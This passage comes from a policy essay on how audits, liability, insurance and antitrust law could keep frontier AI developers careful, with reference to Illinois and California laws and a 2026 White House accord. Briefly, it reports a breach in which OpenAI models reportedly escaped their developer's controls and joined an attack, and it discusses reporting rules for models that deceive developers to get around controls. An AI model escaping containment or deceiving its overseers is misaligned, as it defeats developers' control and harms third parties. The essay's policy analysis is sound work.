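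Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish it with a summary, but it may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and has good internal controls. It does not have to test whether a model is safe. Much of the audit covers the developer's own safety framework, a published document that explains how the company judges and manages catastrophic risks.

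The Act also lets the state enforce some promises that customers previously had to take on trust. It can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer writes the framework and can later weaken a promise if it publishes the change and a justification. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less.

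California took a different approach in September 2026, with two laws about the auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire one, but those that do may pay market rates, again provided the fee does not depend on the result. The organizations must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but they do not have to report their findings.

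The other law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI law. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited.

Developers might still choose an audit under SB 813 because it could help them in court. Under the law, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm done by an AI system. If the auditors are too lenient, however, their audits could weaken the threat of liability.

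A federal law could eventually replace this patchwork. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes a bipartisan discussion draft under which the federal government would license and oversee auditors, but developers would still choose and hire them.

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to:

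- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- give an internal team the job of checking those controls;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes any problems.

The accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Under the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. That may help directors who want to prevent an accident, but it does little for customers, who cannot reward or punish a company based on a report they never see.

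| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The public and the state, with redactions |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer | Usually the developer | The law does not require publication |
| White House accord | Only by its own promise | The developer | Presumably the developer | A committee of the developer's board |

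The government is also secretive about its own reviews. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the White House did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on 9 September to release it. Even if the findings have to stay secret, customers could learn something from what the reviewers test and which developers take part.

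Anthropic has also pledged to admit outside evaluators even if other developers don't. Evaluators who work inside a company can see things an annual visitor might miss, such as tests that staff cut short before a release. But a developer that admits evaluators by choice can usually send them away. The pledge would be more convincing if the evaluators could announce that the company had limited their access.

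Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a stricter measure than any of these. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wants qualified outsiders to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model with unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. This would test the model itself instead of the company's paperwork. It would also remove the profit from selling an unsafe model, which a report alone does not do.

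By early October 2026, no American law had yet forced a developer to undergo an audit, so there was no evidence of how well these rules work.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Auditors also sell a service of unverifiable quality, and the developers who pay them may prefer a favourable report, so auditors face the same temptation to be lenient as emissions testers and credit rating agencies. A lenient emissions test was profitable when x > dN. The same condition applies to auditors, where x is the chance that a client leaves after a critical report, d is now the chance that someone exposes a lenient report and puts the auditor out of business, and N is the number of equally valuable clients.

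Catching one illegal pass in 5,000 was enough to keep the garage with 500 customers honest. An auditor with five developers as clients, each with a 50 percent chance of leaving after a critical report, stays honest only if d, the chance that a false pass is caught, is at least 10 percent. Concentration among developers therefore makes auditing harder, because each client is a large part of the auditor's business. An accounting firm that audits AI developers alongside hundreds of other companies would lose a smaller share of its business if one client left, and it has more business to lose in a scandal.

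Banning fees that depend on results still leaves auditors under pressure to please developers, since a developer in Illinois can hire a different auditor the following year. A state could instead choose the auditor and charge the developer. Illinois already divides the cost of administering its law among the large developers, and it could collect auditors' fees the same way.

An independent investigator may still depend on the developer for equipment. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the July breach at Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, adds that METR used a model from the family that had taken part in the attack. An evaluator that cannot afford its own computing power has some reason to stay on good terms with the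 companies it investigates, though this doesn't show that METR was lenient.

Employees may be a cheaper source of information, since safety staff know how thoroughly their company tested a model. The Illinois law forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them, whereas California allows 15 days. An intrusion like the July breach would not automatically qualify. If it injured nobody and caused no more than $1 billion in damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had used deception to get around the developer's controls. The deception would also have to have materially increased catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. The 72 hours do not start until the developer knows what happened,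 and OpenAI reportedly learned from the victim that its models had escaped.

### Why a penalty cannot exceed what a firm can pay

Liability matters most for accidents that harm outsiders. If customers do not leave after such an accident, the developer loses no future profit, and honesty pays only if dL is at least as large as the saving. In the running example, L must be at least 40 when detection is 5 percent and at least 10 when it is 20 percent. This condition does not depend on the price, so a bigger margin would not make the developer more careful.

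Illinois's fines are small relative to developers' revenues, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $3 million about every 24 minutes. If the state detected a fifth of all violations, the expected fine for a later violation would be at most $600,000, which would outweigh only savings smaller than that. Publicity from a fine might hurt a developer more than the payment.

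The Illinois law gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights alone, and damages in an ordinary lawsuit could be far larger. In the earlier example, an unsafe unit has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that costs 120. A seller that had to pay for all the harm would save 2 by being careless but lose an average of 6, so it would be careful whatever the unit sold for.

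But if the seller has assets worth only 30 per unit, the average penalty is 5 percent of 30, or 1.50, and skimping is profitable unless the seller also has a reputation to lose. The penalty is the same whether the accident costs 120 or 12,000, because the victims can't collect more than 30. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. If customers leave after the accident, the seller also has no future profits from which to compensate the victims.

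Trout points out that the prospect of a government rescue also limits what a firm can lose. If a developer becomes so important that the government would not let it fail, its owners may expect taxpayers to bear part of the cost of a disaster.

### Turning a rare disaster into a regular bill

Insurance normally makes people less careful because someone else pays for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. In his December 2025 analysis, Trout asks when insurers can more than offset this effect. He first looks for reasons a firm would take too little care without insurance, such as having too few assets to pay for the harm. He then asks whether insurers are able and willing to correct this. They can inspect a firm, charge it according to its risk, require a deductible, or refuse to cover it.

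Here, "fee" means the price of the insurance, to avoid confusion with the reputation premium. In the accident example, an unsafe unit causes average harm of 6, so an insurer that could spot carelessness would charge a careless seller 6 more per unit. The seller would pay this every period, not just after an accident, and even a seller that could never pay 120 could potentially afford it. The seller still does better to be careful if the insurer notices at least a third of carelessness, because the extra fee then averages at least 2, the amount that carelessness saves.

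An insurer has a stronger reason than an ordinary auditor to look for problems, because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. An auditor can lose a client by being too strict but may face no consequences for years if it is too lenient.

The firms that most need the discipline of insurance have the least reason to buy it. The seller with assets of 30 can expect to pay 1.50 per unit if it is careless and uninsured, whereas being careful costs 2, so it would rather stay uninsured. Trout therefore thinks that a law would have to require insurance, and he recommends requiring it only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. He sees less need to require it for small risks and accidents that harm customers.

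He also wants a single specialist insurer to cover the few major developers. Insurers have sometimes charged too little for a risk to win market share, and developers could play competing insurers off against one another, as drivers do with emissions testers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then pay part of the cost of its rivals' accidents, which would give it a reason to insist on strict inspections. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because it would in effect be judging itself.

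Such a mutual would resemble a guild for AI developers. It could use its safety rules to keep newcomers out, and its meetings would give rivals a chance to discuss matters other than safety. Its members might also agree to be lenient with each other if they all expected the government to pay for the largest losses. Trout says that his employer, an AI insurer, did not fund the research.

Trout quotes critics who doubt that insurers regulate well. Some insurers have encouraged firms to complete checklists or hide information instead of reducing the danger. Frontier AI is a hard case for insurers because they have no long record of accidents from which to calculate premiums. Insurers can also run out of money. One that could pay for a billion-dollar cyberattack might cover only a small part of the damage from a pandemic, and no policy could compensate anyone for human extinction. For dangers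 on that scale, protection has to come mainly from rules that prevent the accident.

### Agreements on safety, speed and price

Developers could also agree with one another to restrain themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat price fixing and similar conduct as illegal whatever its effects, and judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

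Agreements on safety standards are the easiest to defend. Developers can test one another's models, share reports of near misses or agree on how to measure a danger, and still compete on price. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead adds that they could pool computing power for safety work, which would help smaller companies that cannot afford enough of their own. Shared research would also help with safety projects that may cost more than any single developer can earn from them.

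OpenAI and Anthropic tried a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released. Felstead suspects that fear of antitrust regulators may have kept them from doing more. The White House accord now commits its signatories to meet and set common standards. They will have to avoid standards that only large companies can afford to follow.

An agreement to pause development is harder to defend, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the classic offences under the Sherman Act. Developers might agree to stop work on a certain kind of model when tests find a dangerous capability, and to resume once they have adequate safeguards. This could remove much of the pressure to race. If it cut the yearly chance that a rival's breakthrough ends a developer's business from 30 percent to zero, the premium needed at a detection probability of 20 percent would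 fall from 5.87 to 1.11.

Felstead finds a similar problem in OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Stopping might count as OpenAI's own decision, which the law allows, but assisting presumably requires the other project's consent, and that could make the whole arrangement an agreement between competitors. By the same logic, Anthropic's decision to make pausing depend on its rivals may be lawful as long as the company does not negotiate the terms with them.

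An agreement on price would directly protect the margins that Klein and Leffler say honest sellers need, but it is also the kind of agreement that American law is least likely to excuse.

### The engineers who blamed competition for bad work

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an argument much like Kranton's. The society's code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. Engineers could discuss fees with a client only after the client had chosen them, so clients could not compare quotes. When the government sued, the society replied that competitive bidding would push fees down and tempt engineers to lower the quality of their work, which might make buildings and bridges unsafe.

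The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether low fees led to dangerous work. Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, and a court applying the rule of reason could not excuse a restraint on the ground that competition itself was harmful. The Court reasoned that exempting sellers of dangerous goods from competition would leave little of the Sherman Act. It accepted that professional rules could be lawful if they regulated competition instead of suppressing it.

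The ruling suggests that AI developers could not defend a minimum price by arguing that it makes them more careful, even if that were true. They would have to persuade Congress instead. The ruling may also make a joint pause harder to defend, because courts applying the rule of reason weigh effects on competition, and the main benefit of a pause is safety. Developers would do better to argue that a common test helps competition by letting clients compare products.

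The Court's caution is understandable, because the engineers had a financial interest in higher fees and no obligation to spend the extra money on safer designs. In the running example, a price agreement keeps sellers honest only if buyers are likely enough to catch cheating. If buyers never catch it, higher prices make cheating more profitable.

### Proposals to clear safety cooperation

Felstead proposes several ways to reassure developers without legalizing cartels. One is to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, where antitrust law normally triples them. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. Felstead suggests allowing only pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited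 time and remain open to review.

Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cyber threats. Some AI safety research might already qualify, but Felstead thinks an explicit exemption would be more prudent.

Regulators could act sooner than Congress. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines that had described legally safe forms of cooperation between competitors. The agencies could issue new ones that cover AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the withdrawal, was chairing the commission by March 2026. Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, though this is slower and requires disclosing the plan to a potential prosecutor.

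Even if the law allowed an agreement, developers might not keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to restrain themselves when they can hide their progress, and a developer that doubts its rivals' honesty might break a pause before they do. Auditors who can check that every developer has stopped would therefore help agreements as well as customers. Fines are unlikely to be enough. In the earlier example of two colluding sellers in a race, skimping was profitable if winning was worth more than 260. A penalty of 10 per unit, even if certain to be imposed, would raise that threshold only to 310.

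### Should governments tolerate concentration?

The case for tolerating a concentrated industry combines several results. With only a few sellers, margins may stay high enough to make a good reputation worth protecting, and a larger seller can spread the cost of safety research over more sales. In most of the race models, developers also rush less when they have fewer competitors. Inspectors would have fewer companies to watch, and three developers could agree on a pause more easily than ten. A large developer can also pay a larger penalty.

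Governments may not have much choice. Felstead cites the research organization RAND's view that the market for general-purpose models has some features of a natural monopoly, where a single firm can serve everyone most cheaply. He also mentions near monopolies in the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Some people dispute that the AI industry is too concentrated.

One argument against concentration is that colluding sellers can set prices that take the whole gain from trade. Concentration also makes it harder for customers to leave, and the ability to leave improved quality more than anything else in Huck and colleagues' experiment. Finally, concentration does not guarantee the high margins that are supposed to justify it, since prices for AI models have been falling even though there are few large sellers.

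Political power is harder to measure. A few very profitable companies can lobby effectively against strict audits or large penalties. They may also become so important that a government hesitates to shut one of them down. The Department of War could move work away from Anthropic during their dispute because it had other suppliers. Having a choice of suppliers therefore gives a government leverage, but the dispute was about Anthropic's own restrictions, so it doesn't show that a government will use that leverage for safety.

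Audits weaken the case for protecting margins. With δ at 0.9, competing sellers can sustain high quality if detection is at least 5.6 percent, and colluding sellers who charge 10 need only 3.7 percent. Collusion improves quality only when detection is between those figures, and an audit that raised detection by two percentage points would have the same effect. If audits raised detection from 5 to 20 percent, competing sellers could stay honest at a price of 5.11. Buyers would gain 4.89 per unit, compared with 2 from low-quality goods, so the audits would be worthwhile even if they cost buyers 2.80 per unit.

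Margins matter more when developers are racing. If a rival's breakthrough has a 30 percent chance of ending each developer's business in any period, competing sellers need a detection probability of at least 29.4 percent, and colluding sellers need 19.6 percent. An audit would have to be much better to make up the difference. A fine would also help. At 10 per unit, it removes the need for a premium whenever the detection probability is at least 20 percent, however short-sighted the developer is, provided it pays the fine soon after cheating.

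This favours trying audits and penalties before protecting developers from competition. A competition authority could allow joint safety research and still block a merger between the two leading developers. The strongest remaining argument for having few developers is that they may race less, even without higher prices or collusion. The first Illinois audits, due in 2028, should give some idea of whether audits and penalties work. If developers that receive critical reports keep their customers but replace their auditors, the state will need to choose the auditors itself and raise the fines.
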